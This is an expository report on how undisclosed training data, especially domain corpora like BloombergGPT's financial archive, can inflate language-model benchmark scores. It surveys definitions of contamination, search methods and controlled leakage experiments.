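# Benchmark contamination from domain-specific pretraining corpora: how undisclosed training text can inflate scores on specialised tests

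## How text from a professional field can enter a test score

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test material in an AI model's training text. This material may be the test questions, equivalent questions, or documents that give away the answers. Contamination can raise a model's score without a matching improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. In finance, law and medicine, it can arise because developers train models on large collections of professional documents and test writers take their questions from the same kinds of document. A model that does well on a finance test may have learned finance, but it may also have been trained on similar tasks, on the test questions, or on the reports that contain the answers. If the developer keeps the training text secret, readers cannot tell from the score alone which of these explanations applies.

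### Models, corpora and benchmarks

In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Some developers later train the finished model further in the same way, often on a *domain corpus* (a large body of text from one professional field, such as company filings, court opinions or medical papers). This is called *continued pretraining*. *Fine-tuning* is a much shorter stage that trains the model on worked examples of tasks.

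BloombergGPT is an old model, but Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) described its domain corpus in unusual detail. Their paper, *BloombergGPT*, presents it as the first large language model for finance. The team trained a new 50-billion-parameter model on a mixture of public text and documents that Bloomberg, a financial data company, had collected over decades. The corpus contained 363 billion tokens of financial text (51.27%) and 345 billion of general text (48.73%). Web pages from sites with financial content made up 42.01% of the whole corpus, news 5.31%, company filings 2.04%, press releases 1.21% and Bloomberg's own journalism 0.70%. The documents in Bloomberg's archive date from March 2007 to July 2022. Bloomberg did not release them, and *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on an open alternative, lists the closed data and model among BloombergGPT's drawbacks.

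The team stopped training after 569 billion of the 709 billion available tokens because the model was no longer improving on text set aside for checking, so the model never saw about a fifth of the corpus. *Exposure* means that a model saw an item or document in training. A document's presence in a corpus makes exposure likely but does not prove it.

A *benchmark* is a standard test for comparing models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents some task or capability and that a research community adopts as a shared standard. Each item pairs an input with a correct output, and the metric summarises the results as a number, such as the percentage of correct answers. The definition requires that the test data be distinct from the training data. This was easy when researchers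 split one dataset in two and trained on one part. Now, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* explains, models train on much of the internet, and evaluators neither know nor control what a model was trained on.

### Five degrees of overlap

A benchmark can test recall with a closed question, such as asking for a company's revenue in 2021 with no document attached. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this with several models for thousands of companies and years, using the wording "What was the revenue of {company} in financial year {year}?" An open version of the question tests reading by attaching the annual report and asking the model to find the figure in it. Training text can overlap with either version in at least five ways, which differ in how much of the answer they reveal.

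Training text can contain exact benchmark questions, usually with their answers. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list the common routes. A web crawl may pick up the benchmark's own files, or a blog post or teaching notes that reproduce the questions. Fine-tuning collections may include similar questions and answers, and a developer may deliberately add test items to improve a model's leaderboard rank. A model that has memorised the pair "revenue in 2021, $4.2 billion" can answer from memory whether or not the test supplies the source report.

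**Semantic duplicates** are items with different wording but the same content, so learning one is enough to solve the other. "How much did the company take in sales in fiscal 2021?" is a semantic duplicate of the revenue question. A search for matching strings of words would probably miss it.

The training text can include **other items from the same distribution** as the test, but none of the test items themselves. For example, a model tested on company revenue may have seen questions and answers about the revenue of other companies. These do not supply the missing figure, but they show that the answer should be the consolidated total, in millions of dollars, written as a bare number.

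*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) defines these three degrees. It divides a contaminated model's training data into clean data, which is unrelated to the test, and a contaminating set. Contamination is exact if the contaminating set is a subset of the test. It is semantic if every test item has a counterpart in the set with the same meaning, such as a paraphrase by a person or a model. It is "domain-level" if the set and the test come from approximately the same distribution, as two random halves of one benchmark do.

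Chai and colleagues also measured how much each kind raises accuracy. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on general instructions plus a small set of leaked benchmark items, each repeated three times, and another copy on the same number of general examples with no leaked items. The table gives the accuracy of both copies of LLaMA-3-8B, a model with downloadable parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

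| Items in the test | MMLU, clean copy | MMLU, contaminated copy | TruthfulQA, clean copy | TruthfulQA, contaminated copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | 57.6% | 92.1% | 47.4% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrases of leaked items | 56.5% | 90.1% | 46.7% | 98.1% |
| Other items from the same benchmark | 54.9% | 66.9% | 45.2% | 92.8% |

Rewording the leaked items hardly reduced the advantage. On MMLU questions that the contaminated copy had never seen, the gain fell to 12 percentage points, and to about seven for the two other models in the experiment, but on unseen TruthfulQA questions it stayed close to 48 points. Since memory of particular items cannot explain a gain on unseen ones, the model must have learned something that holds across TruthfulQA, perhaps that the answer contradicting a popular belief tends to be right. These effects were measured in a harsh set-up, with repeated exposure in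 a short, late stage of training. The same items might raise scores far less if they were scattered once through hundreds of billions of tokens.

**Source documents.** A source document is the filing, paper or ruling that someone used to write a test question, and it contains the answer. For the revenue question, it is the annual report. The model was not trained on the question, but it was trained on the page where the figure appears. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case called raw text contamination, in which a model was trained on the original text behind a test but not on the labels that annotators later added. Its example is a test of finding names in Wikipedia text. A model trained on Wikipedia with its link markup already has information about where some of the names begin and end.

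Earlier papers made a similar distinction. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) separated contamination with inputs and labels from contamination with inputs alone. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) tested both kinds by adding either the bare test texts or the texts with prompts and correct answers to the pretraining data. The distinction makes sense for many language tasks, where the label is a human judgement that does not appear in the text. It is less useful in finance, because the correct answer to the revenue question is a number printed in the report, so a model trained on the input alone has also seen the answer.

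**General text from the field.** Other companies' reports, market news and accounting textbooks are at the far end of the range, since none of them contains the figure a question asks for. A model can learn from them that "net sales" and "revenue" often refer to the same line, that numbers in a table headed "in millions" must be multiplied by a million, and that parentheses mark a loss. This knowledge helps the model find the right row when the annual report is attached. Without the report, it only helps the model make a plausible guess, but a guess can sometimes be marked correct. Shah and colleagues accepted any answer within 10% of the true figure, so for a company with steady sales, a model that remembered the 2020 figure could be marked correct for 2021.

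BloombergGPT offers evidence that what a model learns from text of this kind carries over to documents it has not read. Wu and colleagues tested how well the model predicted financial documents that were all later than its training set, after removing any duplicates between the two. It beat three general models on every type of document. Its lead was largest on company filings, which Wu and colleagues thought were largely missing from the public datasets because they circulate as PDFs. Exposure to those particular filings cannot explain the result, but companies repeat much of their language from one year's report to the next, so part of the advantage may come from familiar phrasing. Predicting a filing's wording well also does not show that a model can analyse it.

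### What the definitions leave out

An annual report may contain a sentence, such as "Revenue for fiscal 2021 was $4.2 billion", that is nearly a semantic duplicate of a benchmark's simplest revenue question. It has no such sentence for questions about something it does not state outright, such as growth in revenue per employee over two years. The report as a whole is neither a subset nor a paraphrase of the benchmark, and it does not come from the same distribution as the test items, which are short questions with answers. Market news and textbooks are even less similar to the benchmark.

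The word "domain" can be confusing here because Chai and colleagues use "domain-level contamination" to mean more items from the same test, not a domain corpus such as BloombergGPT's archive. Such a corpus meets none of their three definitions of contamination, but it is hardly "unrelated" to a finance test either, so it fits neither of their categories. That gap is reasonable in a paper whose experiments leak benchmark items, but it means a developer could train on every document used to write the test and still truthfully report no contamination at any of the three levels.

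A domain corpus and a test in the same field normally share sources, because professions keep their facts in public records that both corpus builders and test writers use. The two can therefore overlap without a leak or bad faith. Most of the filings in BloombergGPT's archive came from EDGAR, the online database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Wu and colleagues tested the model on five public finance benchmarks, one of which used earnings reports of S&P 500 companies and another of which used financial agreements filed with the SEC.

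*BloombergGPT: A Large Language Model for Finance* says that unlabelled versions of the texts in its in-house tests were likely to occur in the archive used for training, and that rival models might have seen some of them on the web too. On one of these tests, which asks whether a news story is good, bad or neutral for investors' confidence in a company, BloombergGPT scored 79.63 out of 100 and the three other models scored between 14 and 21. Random guessing among three labels would score roughly 33, so the other models did worse than chance, which suggests that they had trouble with the form of the task. The published scores don't show how much of BloombergGPT's lead came from knowing finance, how much from having read the same stories in training, and how much from handling the format better.

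Researchers disagree about how broadly to define contamination. *DCR* (2025), a scheme for scoring contamination risk, defines it broadly. The contaminated training sets for its "semantic level" included general news articles, for a test on the truth of public statements, and open textbooks of basic mathematics, for a test of school arithmetic. By that definition, nearly any broadly trained model is contaminated. This report counts source documents as contamination because they reveal answers, but does not count general text from the field.

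### Practice on the task

A model can also score higher by practising the kind of task used in a benchmark, without seeing test items or source documents. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and say it "is not a malpractice". Their examples include mixing question-and-answer templates into pretraining and choosing pretraining text by how much it raises benchmark scores. In the revenue case, a developer might train a model to pull numbers out of invented financial tables. The model would learn no facts about any real company, but it may become much better at the open version of the question.

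Practice on a test's task needs separate treatment because it can occur alongside any of the five degrees of overlap. A domain corpus may contain exercises with solutions, and a developer who builds a finance model will often fine-tune it on finance questions as well. Training on "other items from the same distribution", such as half of a benchmark, is also task practice. But task practice can use material from any source, and its benefit may carry over to other tests in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the effect large enough to distort comparisons between models.

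### When recall counts as competence

Shah and colleagues treat a correct answer to the closed revenue question as knowledge, which is right for their purpose of measuring what models know about US-listed companies. They asked about 197,011 combinations of company and year, from 1980 to 2022. Llama-3-70B-Chat gave the correct revenue for 54.17% of companies in 2017 and for 6.32% in 1995. It also did better on large companies, and a tenfold increase in market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The training text of these models is secret, but the pattern is what one would expect if recall increases with the amount of text about a company and a year. Training on annual reports is how a model gains knowledge of American companies' finances, so it would make no sense to subtract the effect of that training from a score meant to measure that knowledge.

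When a test supplies the report along with the question, the score supports a different claim, such as "this model can find the right figure in a long financial document". A model that remembers the figure from training can answer correctly without finding it in the report, and this failure will show on the next report, which did not exist when the model was trained. Remembering the figure counted as competence in the closed test, but here it inflates the score. Wu and colleagues separated the two abilities in their tests of general knowledge, defining knowledge as the ability to recall information seen in training and reading comprehension as the ability to answer from the text presented.

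Asking the question both with and without the report helps somewhat. If a model gives the correct revenue without the report, its success with the report is weak evidence of reading. If it succeeds only with the report, it is less safe to infer that it read the answer there, because it may have recognised the number among the hundreds on the page, as people recognise names they could not have recalled.

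Some exposure counts as inflation under almost any claim about what a score shows. If a developer had trained a model on Shah and colleagues' own list of questions and answers, the model would know those revenues, but its score would overstate how well it knew profits, debts or anything else not on the list. A benchmark is a sample, and its score is useful as evidence about cases outside that sample. Eriksson and colleagues discuss the wider difficulty as one of construct validity, which means that a test measures what its makers say it measures. They report the criticism that professional exams reward what language models are already good at, and that a lawyer's work does not consist of answering bar questions. Removing leaked items from a contaminated bar exam would therefore fix the contamination but not this mismatch between the exam and legal work.

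### The missing second score

*Inflation* is the difference between a model's actual score and the score the same model would have had without the exposure, where the exposure is of a kind that the claim rules out. Let *D* be the training text, *E* the part of it that the claim rules out, and *D′* the same text with *E* replaced by an equal amount of harmless material. Then

inflation = score after training on *D* − score after training on *D′*.

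Chai and colleagues make the same comparison between a contaminated model and a clean one. They kept the number of training examples equal because the clean model would otherwise also have had less training, which is the same reason *D′* needs a replacement for *E*.

The replacement text determines what the difference in scores measures. In a hypothetical example, a finance model scores 70% on questions about 200 annual reports, all of which were in its domain corpus. A twin whose corpus had 200 other companies' reports in their place scores 62%. A second twin, trained on general web pages instead of the entire domain corpus, scores 50%. If the test is meant to measure how well the model handles unfamiliar reports, inflation is eight points, and the remaining 12 are what the model gained from the rest of the corpus. Comparing the finance model only with the second twin would show a 20-point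 difference, with no way to separate the inflation from that gain.

Outsiders can almost never run this comparison. They see only the score after training on *D*. To get the other score, they would have to search the training text to identify *E* and then retrain the model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the pretraining data of most recent models is not public, and that retraining all models on the same data would be infeasible and too expensive. *FinGPT* put the cost of training BloombergGPT, a small model by current standards, at about 0.65 million hours of processor time, or $2.67 million. Only Bloomberg could, in principle, have paid for a second run without the documents behind a given test, because nobody outside the company had the archive.

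Comparing a model with a separately trained one is a poor way to measure how much exposure to source documents inflated its score. On ConvFinQA, the benchmark built from S&P 500 earnings reports, BloombergGPT scored 43.41% against 36.31% for the best of the three general models, but the two differ in size, languages and nearly all their training text. When a developer continues pretraining a published general model on a domain corpus, the earlier version is a better reference, and anyone can test it. Chai and colleagues use such a version where no strictly clean model is available. The earlier version may already have been trained on some of the same filings from the open web, in which case the comparison understates the effect of exposure. The change in score also combines the effects of the source documents, the rest of the corpus and any practice on the task, so an evaluator without the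 training text cannot say how much of the change is inflation.

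## Searches of open corpora and experiments that add test material on purpose

A few developers publish their models' training text as well as the parameters. With these *open-data models*, anyone can search the corpus for test material. A search shows which items a model probably saw, but not how much the exposure raised its score. To measure the effect, researchers add test material to the training text on purpose and compare the resulting model with one trained without it. Nearly all of this work concerns tests of coding, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, so it provides only indirect evidence about a finance or medical corpus.

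### Matching word sequences

The standard search looks for shared *n-grams*, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens. With *n* = 13, a common choice, the search program lists every run of 13 tokens in a test item and checks whether the corpus contains any of them. Two people rarely write the same 13 tokens in a row by chance, so a match usually means that one text was copied from the other, or both from a third.

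Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, applied this method to the whole training corpus of their one-billion-parameter model. For each test item, they calculated the percentage of its tokens that lay inside a matching sequence. They counted items below 20% as clean and items at 80% or more as dirty. They then checked whether the model did better on the dirty items, and worse on the clean ones, than random variation between samples would explain. It did on one benchmark, DROP, which asks questions about short passages, scoring 81.1 on the 5,904 clean items and 85.5 on the 2,960 dirty ones. The effect was no longer significant with 20-token sequences.

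The *clean subset* is the part of a test for which a search found no exposure. Comparing the model's score on this subset with its score on the whole test gives a rough estimate of inflation. On DROP, the model averaged 82.3 overall, about 1.2 points above its clean score. This estimate assumes that the clean items are as hard as the others. Passages with many copies on the web may cover familiar subjects and so be easier, in which case part of the 1.2-point gap is not due to exposure. If the search missed some leaked items, the clean score is inflated too, and the estimate is too low.

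A match also does not prove that the training text contained the answer. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a 13-gram search of 55 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. About 2% to 3% of the benchmark items had a match. Most matches were with source pages, such as articles on the how-to site WikiHow, rather than answer keys. More overlap in a given year's crawls did not make the model better at predicting the answers to the matched items. The search covered only ten files for each year of crawls, so it could easily have missed other copies.

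### Searching by meaning

Word matching is not designed to find semantic duplicates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many it misses. They call training on such duplicates "soft contamination". They searched the training text of Olmo 3, an open-data model, for material from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competition programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries to solve by reasoning) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles).

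Spiesberger and colleagues searched in two stages. First, an embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists, treated as vectors, is close to 1 if they point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The researchers embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all the text from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they kept the 0.1% of training passages with the highest similarity, then took either the closest 100 or a random 100 of these from each of five datasets.

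In the second stage, Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified each pair. A passage counted as a duplicate if it contained the same task as the test problem, a more general task that included it, or the insight needed to solve it. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs classified as duplicates. This stage is necessary because only 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. Below about 0.35, almost none were.

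The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues then rebuilt the filters that developers say they use to remove test items before training, and ran them on the confirmed duplicates.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
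| GPT-3: shared 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

A developer can therefore truthfully report that it filtered out benchmark items while nearly all the semantic duplicates remain. How worrying this is depends on what counts as a duplicate. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same underlying algorithm. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the corpus is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same method solves both, but a programmer who can solve the second still has to notice that the method applies to the first. Other MBPP exercises,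 such as computing the volume of a sphere or picking the even numbers out of a list, are so elementary that any large collection of code will contain them, so the 100% figure reflects the simplicity of MBPP as much as anything particular to Olmo 3.

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one, and 16.5% of such pairs for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. They describe their results as lower bounds because the judge missed duplicates and they sampled only 1% of the pretraining text. But wrong acceptances could still overstate contamination, since one is enough to count a problem as contaminated and the judge assessed hundreds of pairs per problem. The second check reduces this risk. The risk hardly matters for MBPP, because about 40% of the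 sampled close matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain because each problem had only a few duplicates.

At least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards correct answers. The Olmo team had filtered its data but missed these puzzles, and has since fixed the error. Olmo 3's reported ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think direct training on the puzzles is the likely cause. But the score had already risen by about ten points in the previous stage, where they found no copies, so general improvement could also explain some of the later rise.

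### Fine-tuning on duplicates

To see what such duplicates do to scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They wrote most of the duplicates with language models, for instance by generating a new murder mystery from the same clues. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked answers for Olmo 3 to learn from. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the passages in its corpus that were most similar to the test items without being duplicates.

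| Fine-tuning material | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | ZebraLogic, seen half | ZebraLogic, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | – | 46.4% | – | 36.9% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |
| Similar text, no duplicates | – | 68.6% | – | 48.8% | – | 22.9% |

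On MuSR, training on exact copies of test items and training on rewritten ones each raised accuracy by about 20 points, on seen and unseen items alike. Memory of individual mysteries cannot explain this pattern. In a shorter run, exact copies with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy to 87.1%, compared with 82.5% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers. The model seems to have learned a way of solving these mysteries from the model that wrote the answers, which is closer to practising the test task than to seeing leaked answers. On MBPP, by contrast, exact copies helped mainly with the items the model had seen, and reworded ones gave a smaller gain on both seen and unseen items. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy. ZebraLogic is also a poor test of unseen items, because Olmo 3 had already trained on about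 half of the puzzles.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern *shallow generalization*, meaning that gains reach other items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that gains don't reach related benchmarks is weak. For MuSR, the related test was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which accuracy stayed at about 28%. Random guessing scores about 24%, so the test may be too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement. For ZebraLogic, they used a science quiz that contains no logic puzzles. The best match was for MBPP, which they paired with HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. Accuracy on HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates, which is evidence of a broader gain in coding. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that these controls are imperfect.

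The result for similar text matters more for domain corpora, since most of a domain corpus resembles a professional test without duplicating it. Fine-tuning on similar text had little effect on accuracy on MuSR and MBPP and lowered it on ZebraLogic. But for MuSR, even the closest passages in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4, so they were not very similar to the test items. The fine-tuning sets were also small, and the tests measured reasoning and coding. Training on billions of tokens about accounting could have a quite different effect on scores on a test of accounting knowledge.

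In a final experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to use a realistic amount of contamination. For a typical MBPP problem, 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were duplicates, so they estimated a natural rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item. They made four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items and used them to replace 500 of the 10,000 examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen MuSR items was higher than after clean training by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B and by 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

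The word "natural" needs some qualification, because the rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common. The search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's corpus. Duplicates made up 5% of the training set, and over ten passes a model saw versions of each item 40 times. Olmo 3 showed no effect on unseen items after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The two Qwen models showed the effect after five passes and are better evidence for it.

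### The same item with and without exposure

Comparing scores on exposed and unexposed test items can mislead if one group is easier. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by testing two versions of a model on every item, only one of which has learned the answer.

1. Singh generates families of small programming tasks, half of them database queries in SQL and half Python programs. Each task depends on one missing value, such as the threshold in a filter. The model sees an arbitrary key and four candidate values, and a private register links the key to one of them. Nothing in the task indicates which, so a model that has not seen the register can only guess.
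2. A program completes the code with each candidate value and runs it on hidden test data. Singh keeps a family only if the registered value gives the right output in every case and each of the other three fails in at least a quarter of cases.
3. Singh divides the families into halves A and B and trains two *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Adapter A learns the register entries for half A, and adapter B learns those for half B. The rest of their training material is the same.
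4. Both adapters attempt every family 16 times.

The effect of exposure is the average difference between the two adapters on the same family:

effect = (1/*N*) × Σ (accuracy on family *f* with the adapter that learned its entry − accuracy on *f* with the other adapter)

Here *N* is 1,024 for each programming language. Comparing the two adapters is close to comparing *D* with *D′*, which outsiders can almost never do for a commercial model. For a family in half A, adapter A's training text corresponds to *D*, and adapter B's corresponds to *D′* because it has just as many register entries, all about other families.

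| Model and language | Accuracy, unexposed | Accuracy, exposed | Effect (points) | Effect after rewording | Effect after renaming data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

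Across the 2,048 families, exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 points. Rewording the task made almost no difference to this effect. Renaming the tables, columns or data fields reduced it in two of the four cases but did not remove it. However, all three versions of a task kept the same key and the same four candidates, so the model only had to recognise the key, which makes the result less surprising than if the key had changed too.

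These effect sizes should not be applied to other models. Singh repeated each register record 32 times in each of two formats, so each adapter was trained on each fact 64 times in a short fine-tuning run that ended just before the test. A fact on a web page may appear only once in pretraining, followed by trillions of other tokens. Singh also scaled the adapters' influence on the model by factors of 0.28 to 0.44, and a different factor would presumably have given a different effect. Singh trained each adapter only once, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. The experiment shows that exposure to a fact can by itself raise a score when difficulty is held constant.

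### Copies in pretraining

Pretraining experiments are more like ordinary leaks, because the test material is a small part of a large general corpus. They are expensive, so most use small models. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They repeated some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and held back 10,000 for comparison.

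The largest model scored 52.1% on the held-back questions, 67.6% on questions that appeared 4 times in its training text, 82.3% on those that appeared 12 times and 95.4% on those that appeared 144 times. It was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a study of the Chinchilla model recommended for using computing power efficiently. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy of the test questions could add as much as 3 percentage points to the score of a model about half as large, with 774 million parameters, trained at the same ratio.

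Larger models gain more from copies of test questions in their training text, but longer training on new text reduces the gain. When models trained on the same seven billion tokens, 4 copies of a question added 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and 20 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter one. When the smallest model trained for longer on new text, the benefit of 12 copies fell from 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio to nothing measurable at 15 times the ratio. Many recent models train at more than ten times the Chinchilla ratio.

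A faint memory probably influences multiple-choice tests most easily, since a small change in probabilities can change which of four options the model picks. A written solution requires the model to continue correctly for hundreds of tokens. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to the pretraining text of models with up to 344 million parameters. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply towards the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies would be about 2% of its training text, far more than an accidental leak is likely to supply.

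A single copy still left a trace. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how badly each model predicted the reference solutions, a quantity called loss, and fitted it to the usual curve

loss = *E* + *C₀* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. For clean training, *E* came to 3.594. Almost every model with at least one copy of the test set had a lower loss than that. One copy therefore made the solutions more predictable than any amount of clean training would, if the curve holds that far, and yet it did not produce correct answers. In the terms used earlier, this is exposure without inflation.

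The gains from many copies were also fragile. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, accuracy fell to roughly zero at every level of contamination they tested. Sampling answers with more randomness also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by up to a factor of 40, with the largest drops on long solutions. With 316 copies, the extra randomness cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and almost to zero on solutions of 400 tokens. A revenue figure is only a few tokens long, so the extra randomness should affect a memorised figure much less than a memorised proof.

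In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, of one and eight billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted test questions, book passages, biographies and court cases into the training data at random, each between 0 and 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy on the copied items on three benchmarks. Accuracy on other items from the same benchmarks mostly did not improve, and on one benchmark it fell. In a separate run, a model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions failed to answer the originals.

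This conflicts with the fine-tuning studies. Chai and colleagues found that paraphrases raised MMLU accuracy almost as much as exact copies, and Spiesberger and colleagues found the same on MuSR. The stage of training is a likely reason. In fine-tuning, the leaked items are a noticeable share of a small dataset, come last and often have the same format as the test. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the inserted texts together made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The size of the models and how capable they are may also matter. The small models in the MATH experiment could solve almost no problems without help, so they had little ability to adapt a memorised solution to a new problem. No experiment has varied the stage of training while keeping the model, the items and the number of repetitions the same.

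Experiments with facts about people gave a different result from those with test questions. Wei and colleagues generated biographies with details such as birthplace, university and email address, and trained one set of models on many paraphrases of each biography. These models could supply the details when prompted in wording they had never seen. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the eight-billion-parameter model did better after training on paraphrases than on the same number of exact copies, at least when that number was large. Sixteen exact copies were enough for nearly perfect recall when the prompt included most of the biography, but recall was much poorer when it gave only the name. Recall also varied by type of detail, so a model could remember one fact from a document and not another.

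A biography of this kind resembles a company filing much more than a multiple-choice question does. It could serve as a source document, and the experiment shows that a model can learn the answers without seeing the questions.

### How exposure fades

Timing made a large difference in the same models. When Wei and colleagues put all the inserted texts into the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When they put them into the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Bordt and colleagues saw similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. They trained a partly trained version on the questions of four benchmarks, four times each, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. They then continued normal training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. The gain that remained was about 2 points on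 two of the benchmarks and too small to measure on the other two.

Models forget test questions partly because of *weight decay*, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the effect of earlier updates by (1 − γλ). With illustrative values of γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update would survive after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget test questions even faster than this calculation predicts. Using the calculation, they estimated that by the end of training OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, the first 10%. These estimates extrapolate from small experiments and apply to individual test questions; a fact that keeps appearing in new documents would not fade in the same way.

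Two of their other findings limit how far forgetting can be relied on. The model needed new text to keep forgetting. When they trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before the advantage had gone. Models also best remembered the questions that were spread most evenly through training, rather than those that came last.

A score advantage from contamination may also return after it has faded. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes experiments that added test items from a school mathematics benchmark and from MBPP early in the continued pretraining of Qwen2.5 models. The gap between contaminated and clean models shrank as training went on. Later training on the same kinds of task widened it again, to more than 2% in every case but one. Fine-tuning on worked examples usually brought back more of the gap than reinforcement learning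 did.

Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on MATH's training problems and got more mixed results than the other experiments. Models with few or no copies of the test set became better at predicting the test solutions, while models with more than ten copies became worse. Fine-tuning taught the heavily contaminated models some general skill, since their predictions for altered problems improved, but it also overwrote the memorised solutions. The researchers point out that their copies were present throughout pretraining, whereas the other experiments added them in continued pretraining, which may account for the difference in results.

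### What carries over to a domain corpus

Continued pretraining on a domain corpus has several of the features that made the effects of exposure to test material last in these experiments. The corpus comes late in training, so less new text follows it. It is small compared with general pretraining data, and a developer who makes several passes through it will repeat the same documents. Fine-tuning on professional tasks often comes next, and fine-tuning brought back the effects of hidden contamination in the Qwen2.5 models.

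BloombergGPT differs in that its financial documents were part of the training mixture from the start. But it trained on only about 11 tokens per parameter, roughly half the Chinchilla ratio and well short of the training lengths at which Bordt and colleagues saw the effect of contamination vanish. This does not show that BloombergGPT memorised its filings, since most may have appeared only once.

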